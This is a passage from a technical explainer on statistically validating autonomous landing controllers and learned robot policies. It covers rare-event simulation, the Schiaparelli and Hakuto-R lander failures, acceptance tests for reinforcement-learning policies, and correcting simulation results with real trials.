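3. Start from the conditions of those 50 landings and make small random changes to the wind, turbulence and other inputs. Accept or reject each change so that the samples keep the original probabilities, and reject any that brings the bank angle back below the threshold. After a rejection, count the previous conditions again.
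4. Once there are 500 samples above the threshold, find the angle that the worst 10% of them exceed. The chance of exceeding this new angle is about $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches the touchdown limit or the probability is low enough.

If $F_1$ is the event of exceeding the first threshold, $F_2$ the second, and so on, the probability of exceeding the last one is

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

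Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give a combined probability of one in a million. Each stage estimates only the probability of a fairly common event, a landing in the worst tenth, so 500 samples are enough.

Mumm and colleagues found that the aircraft would bank more than 3.6° at touchdown about once in a million landings, and that its nose would point more than 2.5° away from the runway direction equally rarely. The limit for both angles was 5°. Each result took roughly 3,000 to 3,500 samples, though the method usually needs a separate run for each touchdown limit. The reported standard error at that probability was 35%. Ordinary simulation would need about eight million landings to match it, more than 2,000 times as many.

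The true saving is probably smaller. If all the samples were independent, six stages would give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{6 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 500}} = 33\%.$$

Each sample in the later stages starts from a previous one, so the samples are not independent. A figure of 35% leaves almost no room for the extra error this causes.

Mumm and colleagues also capped the steady wind at 5 knots, well below the wind limits the FAA gives as typical for simulation, and left most sensor errors and uncertainty about the aircraft's aerodynamics to later work. Their result shows that the method can estimate very small probabilities, but not that the aircraft would meet the touchdown limits in the winds it would need approval for. Mishra, Schwaiger and colleagues later applied subset simulation to the autoland system of a DA42 research aircraft, using a simulation that included its navigation system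 and sensors (*Efficient Estimation of Probability of Exceeding Performance Limits for Automatic Landing Systems*, 2022). They say the method needs significantly fewer samples than ordinary simulation.

### Failures that give no warning

Subset simulation finds landings with large bank angles by starting from near misses, where the bank angle is moderately large. It therefore works only if landings get worse gradually as conditions approach a failure. Gradual worsening is plausible for a conventional autoland system in increasing wind, although such systems can also change behaviour suddenly, for example when they start the flare or abandon a landing.

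A learned controller may fail much more abruptly. Chowdhury and Joshi's controller can set thrust only to on or off, so a tiny change in a sensor reading can shut off the engine. Even a network with continuous outputs can respond very differently to two similar inputs, and it has no written rules that would show where this happens.

A controller could handle strong gusts well but shut off its engine in a narrow range of light winds. Suppose it meets those winds in one landing out of 10,000 and crashes every time. The first 500 landings of a subset simulation have a 95% chance of missing the problem. Later stages then move towards stronger gusts, where bank angles are larger, and away from the light winds that cause the crashes. The method could report a risk of one in a million when the true risk is 100 times higher.

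The other two methods could miss the same failure. A curve fitted to 500 good landings would show no sign of it. Importance sampling that concentrated on strong gusts would simulate even fewer light-wind landings than usual. Repeating any of these analyses might produce similar answers each time, making the result look more reliable than it was.

Ordinary random simulation doesn't depend on assumptions about where failures occur or whether near misses surround them. A run of 30,000 landings would have a 95% chance of triggering the faulty light-wind response at least once. Developers with a fast simulator should therefore run as many ordinary simulated landings as they can before turning to rare-event methods. Those methods are still useful for investigating known hazards, such as strong gusts, in more detail.

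### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The touchdown probabilities apply to a system working as designed. The standard for malfunctions is stricter. Under the FAA's guidance, a malfunction that prevents both a safe landing and a safe *go-around*, in which the aircraft climbs away to try again, must generally be "extremely improbable", which aviation engineers conventionally take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour.

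In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish such a low rate for software. At 95% confidence, the failure-free formula requires about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years, and any significant change to the software might mean starting again.

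Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that all failure rates seem equally plausible before testing and that a system then runs for $t$ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another $s$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Showing that the chance of failure in the next hour is as low as one in a billion would take about a billion hours of failure-free testing. As with conservative Bayesian inference, only strong evidence from outside the test could justify a much shorter test.

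A fast simulator could produce far more flight hours than real aircraft, but simulated conditions would still differ from real ones. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the simulator omits a hazard that would cause one landing in 1,000 to fail. This alone would add one in ten million to the risk of failure per landing, 100 times a rate of one failure in a billion landings.

Engineers commonly use redundancy to protect against hardware failures. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, both will rarely fail in the same hour. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot assume separately written programs also fail independently, because different programmers can make mistakes that show up in the same situations. Testing whether the programs fail independently at such low rates would take as long as testing the whole system. Learned controllers have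 a similar problem, since several networks trained in the same simulator could all learn from the same error in its model of the engine.

For conventional software, regulators therefore also rely on evidence about how engineers specified, wrote and checked the program. This evidence is harder to provide for a neural network, which has no hand-written rules to inspect.

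## Planetary landers that failed outside their simulated conditions

The European test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in October 2016, and Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lander operated by the Tokyo company ispace, crashed on the Moon in April 2023. Both used landing software written by engineers, not learned controllers. Engineers had tested the software in many simulated landings, but each lander encountered a condition during descent that the simulations had left out.

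### How Schiaparelli calculated a negative altitude

Schiaparelli was meant to show that the European Space Agency (ESA) could land on Mars, ahead of a larger mission planned for 2020. In *ExoMars 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) gives the findings of the inquiry board he chaired as ESA's inspector general.

The lander had one inertial measurement unit, which sensed rotation and acceleration, and a radar that measured distance to the ground. The software added up the rotation rates from the inertial unit to work out which way the lander was pointing.

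The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, within the range engineers had predicted. As it filled, the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second and briefly turned faster than the inertial unit could measure, so the unit raised a *saturation flag*. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily in one direction at the maximum measurable rate. This made its estimate of the lander's orientation wrong by about 165°, as if the lander were almost upside down.

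The swinging soon died away, and the lander descended normally under its parachute. The radar came on 56 seconds after the parachute opened and gave sensible readings. To convert a radar distance $d$ into an altitude $h$, the software used the estimated angle $\theta$ between the radar's line of sight and the vertical:

$$h = d\cos\theta.$$

When the lander hangs straight down, $\theta$ is close to zero and the altitude is almost the same as the distance. When $\theta$ is 165°, the cosine is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km becomes an altitude of −3.6 km, and the software did not reject this value even though it was below the ground.

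The software compared the readings from the radar and the inertial unit, which differed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any difference would come from a radar fault. They also reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so after five seconds the software used the radar readings anyway and combined them with the wrong angle.

The negative altitude then caused the lander to drop its parachute and fire its engines far too early. The software was designed to shut the engines off once the lander's combined energy from height and speed fell below a set value, and the large negative altitude met that condition immediately. The engines stopped after three seconds, the shortest time allowed, at a height of about 3.7 km. Schiaparelli hit the ground 34 seconds later at roughly 150 metres per second.

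### What the parachute model left out

Before the flight, ESA's team used a single simulator to check that Schiaparelli could meet its landing requirements. They ran Monte Carlo simulations on it, as NASA does for launch vehicles. The simulator's parachute model left out *area oscillations*, in which the canopy repeatedly shrinks and spreads in supersonic air and jerks the lander below. The board concluded that these oscillations alone could explain the lander's fast rotation.

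NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran its own Monte Carlo simulations of the same parachute opening with a more detailed model. In a significant number of them, the lander rotated faster than the inertial unit could measure. Wind-tunnel tests and earlier NASA flights had shown similar parachute behaviour, so the board concluded that ESA should have expected it.

ESA had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of Schiaparelli's parachute, but the board found that the drop would not have revealed the problem. The test would have been subsonic, and the violent forces develop only above about 1.4 times the speed of sound. Autoland manufacturers can check their simulators against a hundred real landings, but ESA had no earlier Schiaparelli descent to check against because this one was the test flight.

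Some pre-flight simulations had shown rotation above 150° per second, but nobody followed them up with a study of the worst case. The team wrongly believed that the saturation flag would last 15 milliseconds. At 150° per second, that would produce an error of about 2°, while an error of 165° takes 1.1 seconds to build up. The flag's duration was a fixed quantity, but nobody had measured it when accepting the inertial unit from its supplier, and nobody tested the unit's behaviour at saturation afterwards. According to the board, the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

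Schiaparelli came down close to the centre of its predicted landing area, so the simulator was good at forecasting where the lander would go, but it was unreliable for anything that depended on how the lander swung under its parachute. Tolker-Nielsen's claim that "results of the MC analysis become meaningless" if one model is not representative enough is therefore a little too sweeping. Simulation could also show the failure once investigators knew which inputs to use. In November 2016, ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reported that simulations of the control system clearly reproduced the early shutdown when given the erroneous information.

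### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

Hakuto-R's software estimated the lander's altitude and compared the estimate with sensor measurements. If a measurement differed too much from the estimate, the software treated it as a sensor fault and ignored it. The engineers had added this filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke.

ispace (2023) published its analysis a month after the crash. On the way to the landing site, the lander flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. The measured altitude jumped accordingly. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports from the company's briefing that the laser rangefinder was right. The filter rejected its reading, though, and kept blocking the sensor's altitude data from then on.

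The lander kept relying on its own altitude estimate and slowed to less than 1 metre per second, the right speed for just above the surface. That estimate was zero when the true altitude was about 5 km. The 3 km drop accounts for only part of that error, and ispace's statement does not explain the rest. At that speed, the lander would have needed at least 83 minutes to reach the ground, but it ran out of fuel first and fell. A fall of 5 km in lunar gravity ends at about 127 metres per second.

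The crater, Atlas, is more than 50 miles wide, so its rim was an obvious hazard. ispace changed the landing site after completing the lander's critical design review in February 2021. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* says the team chose Atlas because it was a more interesting destination. The company ran many landing simulations, but the change of site affected its test plan, and it admitted that the simulations "did not adequately incorporate the lunar environment on the navigation route".

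Both landers had a working altimeter, but its readings conflicted with the software's other estimates. Schiaparelli's software accepted the radar readings but kept a wrong estimate of the lander's angle, while Hakuto-R's rejected the rangefinder readings and kept a wrong estimate of its altitude. Both rules were reasonable for the faults the designers had considered.

### Why more simulated landings would not have helped

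Suppose a simulator never produces some condition that occurs in a share $w$ of real landings. Let $s_0$ be the controller's success probability in the conditions that the simulator does include, and $s_1$ its success probability in the missing one. In service, its success probability is

$$p_{\text{use}} = (1-w)\,s_0 + w\,s_1.$$

The probability of a simulated record with $S$ safe and $F$ unsafe landings, $s_0^{\,S}(1-s_0)^F$, does not depend on $s_1$, the probability of a safe landing in the condition missing from the simulation. By Bayes' rule, the record therefore does not change the approver's opinion of $s_1$, however large $S$ becomes, unless the approver already had reason from outside the test to think that success in the simulated conditions predicts success in the missing one.

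The posterior approval probability $q$ still keeps rising. The table assumes that a controller lands safely in every simulated condition unless it crosses a cliff, in which case it always crashes. The second column gives $1-q$ for a record with no failures, using the uniform prior and the 0.95 target of Jiang and Yang.

| Rollouts | Posterior probability of missing the target, if all are safe | Chance of simulating a cliff, if the simulator has none | Chance of simulating a cliff, if 1 rollout in 1,000 has one |
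|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.048 | 0 | 6% |
| 200 | 0.00003 | 0 | 18% |
| 1,000 | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0 | 63% |
| 3,000 | about $10^{-67}$ | 0 | 95% |

If the simulator has no cliffs, the posterior rule approves this controller at the 58th rollout, and every further rollout makes the approval look safer. But if a fifth of real landings cross a cliff, the true success probability is only 0.80. For Hakuto-R, the probability of crossing a cliff, $w$, was 1 because the lander's only planned route crossed the rim. Its chance of landing was therefore $s_1$, the success probability when crossing a cliff, which no simulation without the rim could measure.

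Adding the condition to the simulator is not always enough either. If one rollout in 1,000 crosses a cliff and crashes, the controller would almost certainly still pass on its average, so the tester also has to examine the few failures or run a limit-risk test over cliffs. JPL found Schiaparelli's fast rotation by using a better parachute model, and ESA would not have found it however many more times it ran the old one.

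### What ESA and ispace did next

The board made 16 recommendations, several of them for the mission then planned for 2020. It asked the project to add area oscillations to the parachute model and to have JPL review the new version, which the project was basing on Schiaparelli's. It also suggested a much simpler test in which a force of varying strength and direction pulls on the lander through the parachute lines. Engineers can use this test to find how much swinging the software tolerates, even if they cannot predict how a real canopy behaves.

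The board wanted *worst-case analysis* alongside the random runs. Engineers would test each uncertain quantity separately, as Hanson and Beard recommend for rockets, and then simulate the landing using the worst values expected in flight. The board also proposed simple checks in the flight software, such as that altitude cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 km to below the ground within a second.

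Tolker-Nielsen says the recommendations fit well with what ESA and its contractors already planned. Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks on ExoMars descent craft* reported that the next lander would carry an inertial unit of a different design. Some of the causes were harder to fix through engineering. The project had dropped its backup electronics for lack of money, and pressure to meet the 2016 launch date encouraged shortcuts in how the software handled faults.

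After its first lander crashed, ispace said it would revise the landing software and simulate a wider range of landing sequences. Its second lander crashed on the Moon in June 2025, again without a good altitude measurement, because the rangefinder delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. ispace (2025) traced the failure to the rangefinder hardware and ruled out the landing software. The most likely explanation was that the rangefinder had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. jatan.space reported that it was a different model from the first lander's because the vendor had discontinued the earlier one.

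The second crash therefore shows that a team can repair one gap in its tests and still lose a lander to another. It is not evidence that the terrain fix failed. After the crash, ispace reselected its landing sensors, expanded its tests and set up a review group with outside experts, at a cost of up to 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million).

### What changes when the controller is learned

The calculation above does not depend on how the controller was made, so it also applies to a neural network. A network could also receive the same bad inputs. Gaudet and colleagues' 2018 controller relies on an estimate of the lander's state, so if it had replaced Hakuto-R's steering software, it would have received an altitude of zero while the lander was still 5 km up.

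Developers can instead train a network on raw sensor readings. *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (2019) describes a network that landed using simulated radar altimeter readings over a map of real Martian terrain. Different positions and speeds can give the same reading, so the best command also depends on earlier readings. The network did remarkably well given how inaccurate the altimeter was near the ground, but the researchers said nobody would want to entrust an expensive lander to it. Such a network might learn to handle cliffs if the training map contains some.

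Learned controllers may do worse than conventional ones in unfamiliar conditions, and those conditions can differ from training in subtle ways. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a simulated lunar lander under random disturbances: an outside force, misaligned thrust and a less efficient engine. They then froze the controller and trained an adversary network to make the lander miss the pad. The adversary had to keep every disturbance within the limits used in training and could change each one only gradually. It still degraded the landings significantly, even though the controller received the current disturbances as part of its input.

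Random draws rarely produce the sustained patterns that an adversary can find. If a simulator picks a new random push, left or right, at each of 20 steps, all 20 will go the same way in only about one rollout in 500,000. A tester could truthfully report that the rollouts covered the full range of forces even if none of them included a steady push.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues then trained the controller against the adversary. The retrained controller coped better with strong disturbances, including some beyond the training range, but was less precise under some milder ones. They call the results preliminary, and their simulated lander is a point mass, which cannot tip over. They did not test a conventional controller against the same adversary, so the experiment does not show that learned controllers are more fragile than conventional ones. Learned controllers have a clearer disadvantage when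 investigators need to explain a failure. ESA's investigators could follow Schiaparelli's software step by step and identify the checks it lacked, which they could not have done with a neural network.

Learned controllers may have an advantage in how widely their developers vary the simulated conditions. Training needs many rollouts anyway, and developers commonly randomise the vehicle as well as the weather. In Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket simulation, drag varies by up to 25% either way, air density by 15% and thrust by 6%, and gusts last for one to three seconds instead of changing at every step.

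*End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) tuned a controller for a lunar lander whose fuel makes up about half its mass at touchdown. The controller plans with a simplified model that ignores fuel slosh, but it was tuned in simulations with many different kinds of slosh. Across 1,000 simulated vehicles, its worst landing error was less than a third of the worst error from a controller tuned on a single simulated version. This was a conventional planning controller with automatically tuned settings, so hand-designed software can benefit from wide randomisation too.

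The researchers knew about slosh and put it in the simulator. Randomising the size or drag of Schiaparelli's parachute would not have made the canopy pulsate if the model could not represent pulsation. The board's oscillating force partly solves this problem because it covers many possible causes of swinging without modelling any of them. Random steps in the ground could have done the same for Hakuto-R. If 1% of simulated landings had crossed a drop of several kilometres, 299 rollouts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such landing.

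## Robots and drones: acceptance tests for learned policies

Engineers at ESA and ispace could inspect and change their own simulators. A customer who buys a learned controller may get only a sealed program or a connection to the supplier's computers, with no information about the training. In the October preprint *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose an acceptance test for such purchases. Their motivating case is a mobile-phone operator that buys antenna-control software from several suppliers, but they tried the method on simulated robots.

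Robotics researchers usually call a learned controller a *policy*. In their work, a rollout can be an attempt at any task, such as walking or reaching a goal.

### One failure score for the task and for safety

The customer needs a simulator of the task. At every step the simulator sends the policy an observation and carries out the action that comes back. At the end of the rollout, the customer records a single score:

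$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy did not complete the task, or if } \sum_t c_t > d, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $c_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$, which the simulator assigns when the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard. The customer chooses the budget $d$, which GS and colleagues mostly set to 100. The customer then calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure probability from the number of failed rollouts, and accepts the policy if the bound is at most 5%. This threshold corresponds to the 0.95 safety target in the landing study.

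The experiments used three tasks from Safety Gymnasium. A four-legged robot had to walk without exceeding a speed limit, while a car and a simpler point-shaped robot had to reach goals and avoid hazards. For each task, the researchers trained one policy with each of four methods: PPO, a similar method called TRPO (trust region policy optimization), and a "Lagrangian" version of each. The Lagrangian versions add a penalty for safety cost, which the training algorithm adjusts to keep the cost near a set limit. The researchers then ran each of the twelve policies for 10,000 rollouts without added noise.

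| Task | Training method | Task failures | Safety violations | Either | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% | Reject |
| Walking | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Reject |
| Walking | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Reject |
| Walking | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Accept |
| Car | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Reject |
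| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Reject |
| Car | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% | Reject |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Reject |
| Point | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Reject |
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Reject |
| Point | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% | Reject |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Accept |

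A customer would accept nine of these policies on task completion alone, including one for a walking robot that broke the safety limit in 99.8% of rollouts. Five pass on safety alone, and two pass on the combined score.

Counting only safety violations can also mislead, because a controller may avoid them by failing at its task. When the researchers added 5% random noise to the sensors of the walking robot trained with PPO, its violation rate fell from 97.5% to zero, but its task failure rate rose from 15.6% to 85.7%. It had probably stopped walking properly. Similarly, a lander that hovers until time runs out never exceeds the touchdown speed limit, but it also fails to land.

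The result still depends heavily on the safety budget. The Lagrangian policies were trained with a cost limit of 25, a quarter of the budget of 100 used to judge them. For the point robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, the upper bound on failure under small adversarial disturbances averaged 3.3% with a budget of 100, 19.9% with 50 and 47.5% with 25. A customer therefore has to decide how much unsafe behaviour to tolerate before looking at the results, just as a buyer of Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket would have to decide how far it may tilt at touchdown.

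### A map of where the policy works

GS and colleagues then added random errors to the policy's observations and to its actions. They used three noise levels for each (0, 5% and 10% of each quantity's range), which gives a grid of nine combinations, or cells. They ran 10,000 rollouts for each cell and decided separately whether to accept it. The accepted cells form the policy's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the customer may use it.

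The table shows failure rates for the three TRPO-Lagrangian policies under bell-curve noise.

| Added noise | Walking | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8%, accept | 4.6%, reject | 2.9%, accept |
| 5% on actions | 13.1%, reject | 4.4%, accept | 3.1%, accept |
| 10% on actions | 36.0%, reject | 4.4%, accept | 3.0%, accept |
| 5% on sensors | 92.0%, reject | 74.1%, reject | 38.9%, reject |
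| 10% on sensors | 92.0%, reject | 83.4%, reject | 67.4%, reject |

No policy passed in any cell with random sensor noise. Noise on the actions hardly affected the car and the point robot, but it ruined the performance of the walking robot, which had the best score without noise. A single overall percentage would not have shown these differences.

The test rejects the car without noise and accepts it with noise, although its failure rate barely changed. In a nine-cell grid, a policy passes with up to about 450 failures in 10,000 rollouts. The car had 460 without noise, and 444 and 435 with it. If its true failure rate were 4.6% in all three cells, each would have about a one-in-three chance of passing. A customer shouldn't draw conclusions from gaps like this, and could resolve most of them with more rollouts.

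The researchers also tested a bounded "adversarial" disturbance, which did far less harm than the random noise. With a 6% adversarial disturbance on its sensors, the point robot failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% under 5% random noise. An adversarial disturbance should do more harm than random noise of the same strength, so the two percentages may measure different things. The random noise scales with each sensor's range, while the adversarial limit may apply to the raw reading. A customer would need to convert both into physical units, such as metres of altitude error, before using either map.

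Some of the preprint's conclusions do not match its tables. The text describes the TRPO-Lagrangian car as unreliable when its commands are delayed but tolerant of randomly varied physics. In the tables, the car passes in seven of twelve delay cells, including all three with the longest delay, but in only one of twelve cells with varied physics, although eight of those also had sensor noise. In a summary table, the walking robot passes for adversarial disturbances because its upper bound averages 3.2% over the grid, even though two of the nine cells fail, with bounds of 5.1% and 6.9%. Averaging hides these failures, which is the problem EASA's separate cap on limit risk is meant to prevent.

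### How far the 90% confidence extends

Testing nine cells gives a policy more chances to pass by luck, just as testing several checkpoints does. If each cell's upper bound has 90% confidence, the chance that at least one of the nine is too low could reach 61%. GS and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error of 10% equally among the cells, which is called a *Bonferroni correction*. Each bound then has 98.9% confidence. The chance that any of them is too low cannot exceed the sum of the nine separate chances, which is 10%, so the 90% confidence holds for the whole grid. The customer can therefore choose any accepted cell after seeing the results. With 10,000 rollouts, the correction lowers the number of failures allowed in each cell only from about 470 to 450.

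The guarantee applies to only one policy and one kind of disturbance. A customer comparing policies from four suppliers looks at four grids, and the chance that all their bounds are correct could be as low as 60%. Dividing the 10% chance of error among all 36 cells would restore the guarantee and lower the number of allowed failures to about 440. Most of the tested policies were far enough from the limit that the decisions about them would not change.

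The guarantee also covers only the noise levels in the grid. If a policy passes at 5% and 10% noise, it will probably pass at 7%, but the calculation does not establish that. The researchers trained only one policy per method and task, so their results do not show how often TRPO-Lagrangian training produces an acceptable policy. They have not yet tried the test on a real deployment but list this as future work.

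Few customers would need 10,000 rollouts for every cell. Passing a single cell at 90% confidence takes 45 rollouts with no failures, 77 with one, or 2,275 with 100. If nine cells shared the permitted error, each would need 88 failure-free rollouts, for a total of 792. GS and colleagues suggest starting with a few rollouts and adding more only where a pass still looks possible. That saves time, but the customer would need a bound designed for repeated checking.

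The researchers also calculate a guaranteed minimum for the average reward, which is much less useful. The point robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 21.7 points, but its guaranteed minimum was −278. The minimum is so low because the formula allows for the worst possible spread of rewards across an assumed range, which the published figures imply was 20,000 points.

### A qualification process tested on drone landing

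A team that trains its own policy can use failed tests to improve it. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for doing this and demonstrates it on autonomous drone landing. The procedure combines standard disturbance tests, statistical bounds on robustness and an analysis of how the failures happen. The US Army funded the work.

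*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of conference slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), describes a seven-step process. The team writes the requirements, builds the simulator, defines the reward and safety rules, trains a policy, tests it, decides whether to approve it, and integrates it into the vehicle. The team repeats the middle steps for each training algorithm it is considering, and uses experience in service to write new requirements. The tests hide part of what the policy can observe, add noise to sensors and actions, delay the inputs and change the surroundings.

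In the landing demonstration, failure rates rose by up to 60% under combined disturbances when training had not prepared the policy for them. A drone that normally fails 5% of landings could therefore fail 65% of them if the increase is in percentage points, or 8% if it is relative. In either case, the drone would miss a 0.95 success target.

The slides give clearer figures for a drone flying around obstacles. The drone kept the minimum distance from them in every baseline trial, in 90% of trials with a new type of obstacle, and in 55% of trials in heavy wind. After the team added wind to the training, the success rate in wind rose to 95%. The slides do not give the number of trials behind these percentages. If there were 20, for example, 19 successes would support only the claim that the success probability is at least 78%. The team had also just trained the drone for wind, so the improvement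 is weak evidence of how it would perform in other conditions.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) decide which disturbances to test by adapting *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, a method that starts with the losses engineers want to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause them. They apply it to a small simulated drone that carries a package through a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 m of the target. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with separate jobs, so they divide the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

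For each phase, they look for actions that are missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed or stopped too soon. Schiaparelli's engine shutdown at 3.7 km would be an example of stopping too soon. They then systematically vary the disturbances to find out when such actions occur. These disturbances include winds of up to 40 mph, sensor delays of up to five frames and blockage of up to half the camera view.

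The developer can use the results to change the training or restrict the operation. If landings go wrong in wind, for example, the developer can train with more wind, penalise fast touchdowns more heavily, or forbid flights above a certain wind speed. Senczyszyn and colleagues say the method cannot give formal guarantees for neural networks. Testing ends when the remaining failures are acceptable for the mission, and the user has to decide what is acceptable. A team could use this analysis to choose the axes of a grid like the one in the previous experiments, then use the upper bounds to decide which cells to approve.

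### Comparing policies is easier than approving one

Most robot-learning laboratories run trials to compare a new policy with an older one, and many report too little detail to support even that comparison. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Only 70 gave the number of trials behind a success rate. Of the 98 that defined success, no two used the same definition. One required a hand to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation. In one system, the policy itself determined when it had reached the goal, and the researchers measured the error at that moment.

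Some laboratories now publish trial counts and a posterior distribution for each policy's success probability. Readers can use these to assess separately whether a new policy is better than an old one and whether it is good enough to approve. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 40 of 50 trials and the new one in 45 of 50. With a uniform prior for each, the probability that the new policy is better is about 91%, but the probability that it meets a 0.95 safety target is only 4%.

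The way people run real trials can also favour one policy. An operator who hopes the new policy will win may place objects slightly more helpfully for it or excuse its failures more readily. In a *blind* trial, the operator does not know which policy is running. *Randomising* the order keeps changes during the day, such as a weakening battery or rising wind, from affecting one policy more than the other. The Toyota Research Institute's robot-learning team has used blind, randomised trials, with 50 on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task.

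Those trial counts suit comparisons but are small for approval. Supporting a 0.95 success-rate target at 95% confidence takes at least 59 trials with no failures, so even 50 successes in 50 real trials are too few. Two hundred simulated trials could support the target with up to four failures, but only for the simulator's conditions.

A simulator can also be good enough to rank policies without predicting their success rates accurately. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used 120 simulated household tasks to test policies that had been trained only on real-world data. The best policy succeeded 28.0% of the time, and the next best 15.5%. Results on the whole set correlated with results on real-world benchmarks, which supports using the simulator to choose between policies. But an approver needs the success rate itself, and a simulator that scored every policy exactly 20 percentage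 points too high would still correlate perfectly with real-world results.

The same caution applies to posteriors. Yang and colleagues calculate one over scene conditions, such as camera position, to find which are most closely linked to success. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{conditions} \mid \text{success}) \propto P(\text{success} \mid \text{conditions})\, P(\text{conditions}).$$

A policy that succeeds 90% of the time in good light and 60% in poor light gives the same posterior as one that succeeds 9% and 6% of the time, because the posterior depends only on the ratio of the two success rates. A developer can use the posterior to find weaknesses, but not to determine whether the policy meets a safety target.

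### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Real trials measure the success rate that an approver needs, but Gao and colleagues point out that each one uses time, equipment and energy, often needs a person to supervise or reset the robot, and may break something. The correction that Badithela and colleagues applied to robot arms, based on paired real and simulated trials, is an example of *prediction-powered inference*. This statistical method gets more information from each real trial by using simulation to predict its result.

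For each of $n$ real trials, let $Y_j$ be 1 if trial $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $Z_j$ be the score of its simulated copy. If a much larger batch of $N$ simulations has scores $Z'_i$, the corrected success rate is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z'_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - Z_j).$$

The second term estimates the simulator's bias.

Suppose a drone makes 100 real landings, and the tester simulates each one again.

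| | Simulated copy safe | Simulated copy unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Real landing safe** | 88 | 1 |
| **Real landing unsafe** | 7 | 4 |

The drone landed safely 89 times in reality and 95 times in the simulated copies, so the estimated bias is −6 percentage points. If it lands safely in 96% of 10,000 further simulations, the corrected rate is 90%. With a target of 95%, the simulations alone would have led to approval.

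The precision depends mainly on how much the paired results differ:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Z')}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-Z)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0384}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.0764}{100}} = 0.028.$$

The 100 real landings alone would give a standard error of 0.031. Matching the corrected estimate's standard error without simulation would take about 128 real landings, so the pairing reduces the number of real landings needed by 22%. That is close to the 20–25% reduction that Badithela and colleagues achieved.

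A tester can do slightly better by giving the simulations less weight when they predict poorly. With the best weight and a very large batch of simulations, the fraction of real trials saved is $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real results and their simulated copies. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.51 and the saving rises to 26%, while a correlation of 0.9 would save 81%. If a simulator gets only the average success rate right and can't predict which trials will fail, $\rho$ and the saving are both close to zero.

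Savings are also hard to achieve when failures are rare. Suppose 59 real landings and their simulated copies are all safe. Every difference is then zero, and the formula gives a bias of exactly zero with no uncertainty, which cannot be right after 59 trials. A more careful calculation starts from

$$P(\text{real unsafe}) \le P(\text{simulated unsafe}) + P(\text{simulated safe, real unsafe}).$$

More simulation can measure the first probability on the right to any precision. Only real trials can put an upper bound on the second, which is at most 5% at 95% confidence if 59 pairs produce no disagreement. But 59 real landings, all safe, would support the 0.95 target without any simulation. Pairing is therefore most useful for policies that fail fairly often, and it helps an approver little when the candidate has no recorded failures.

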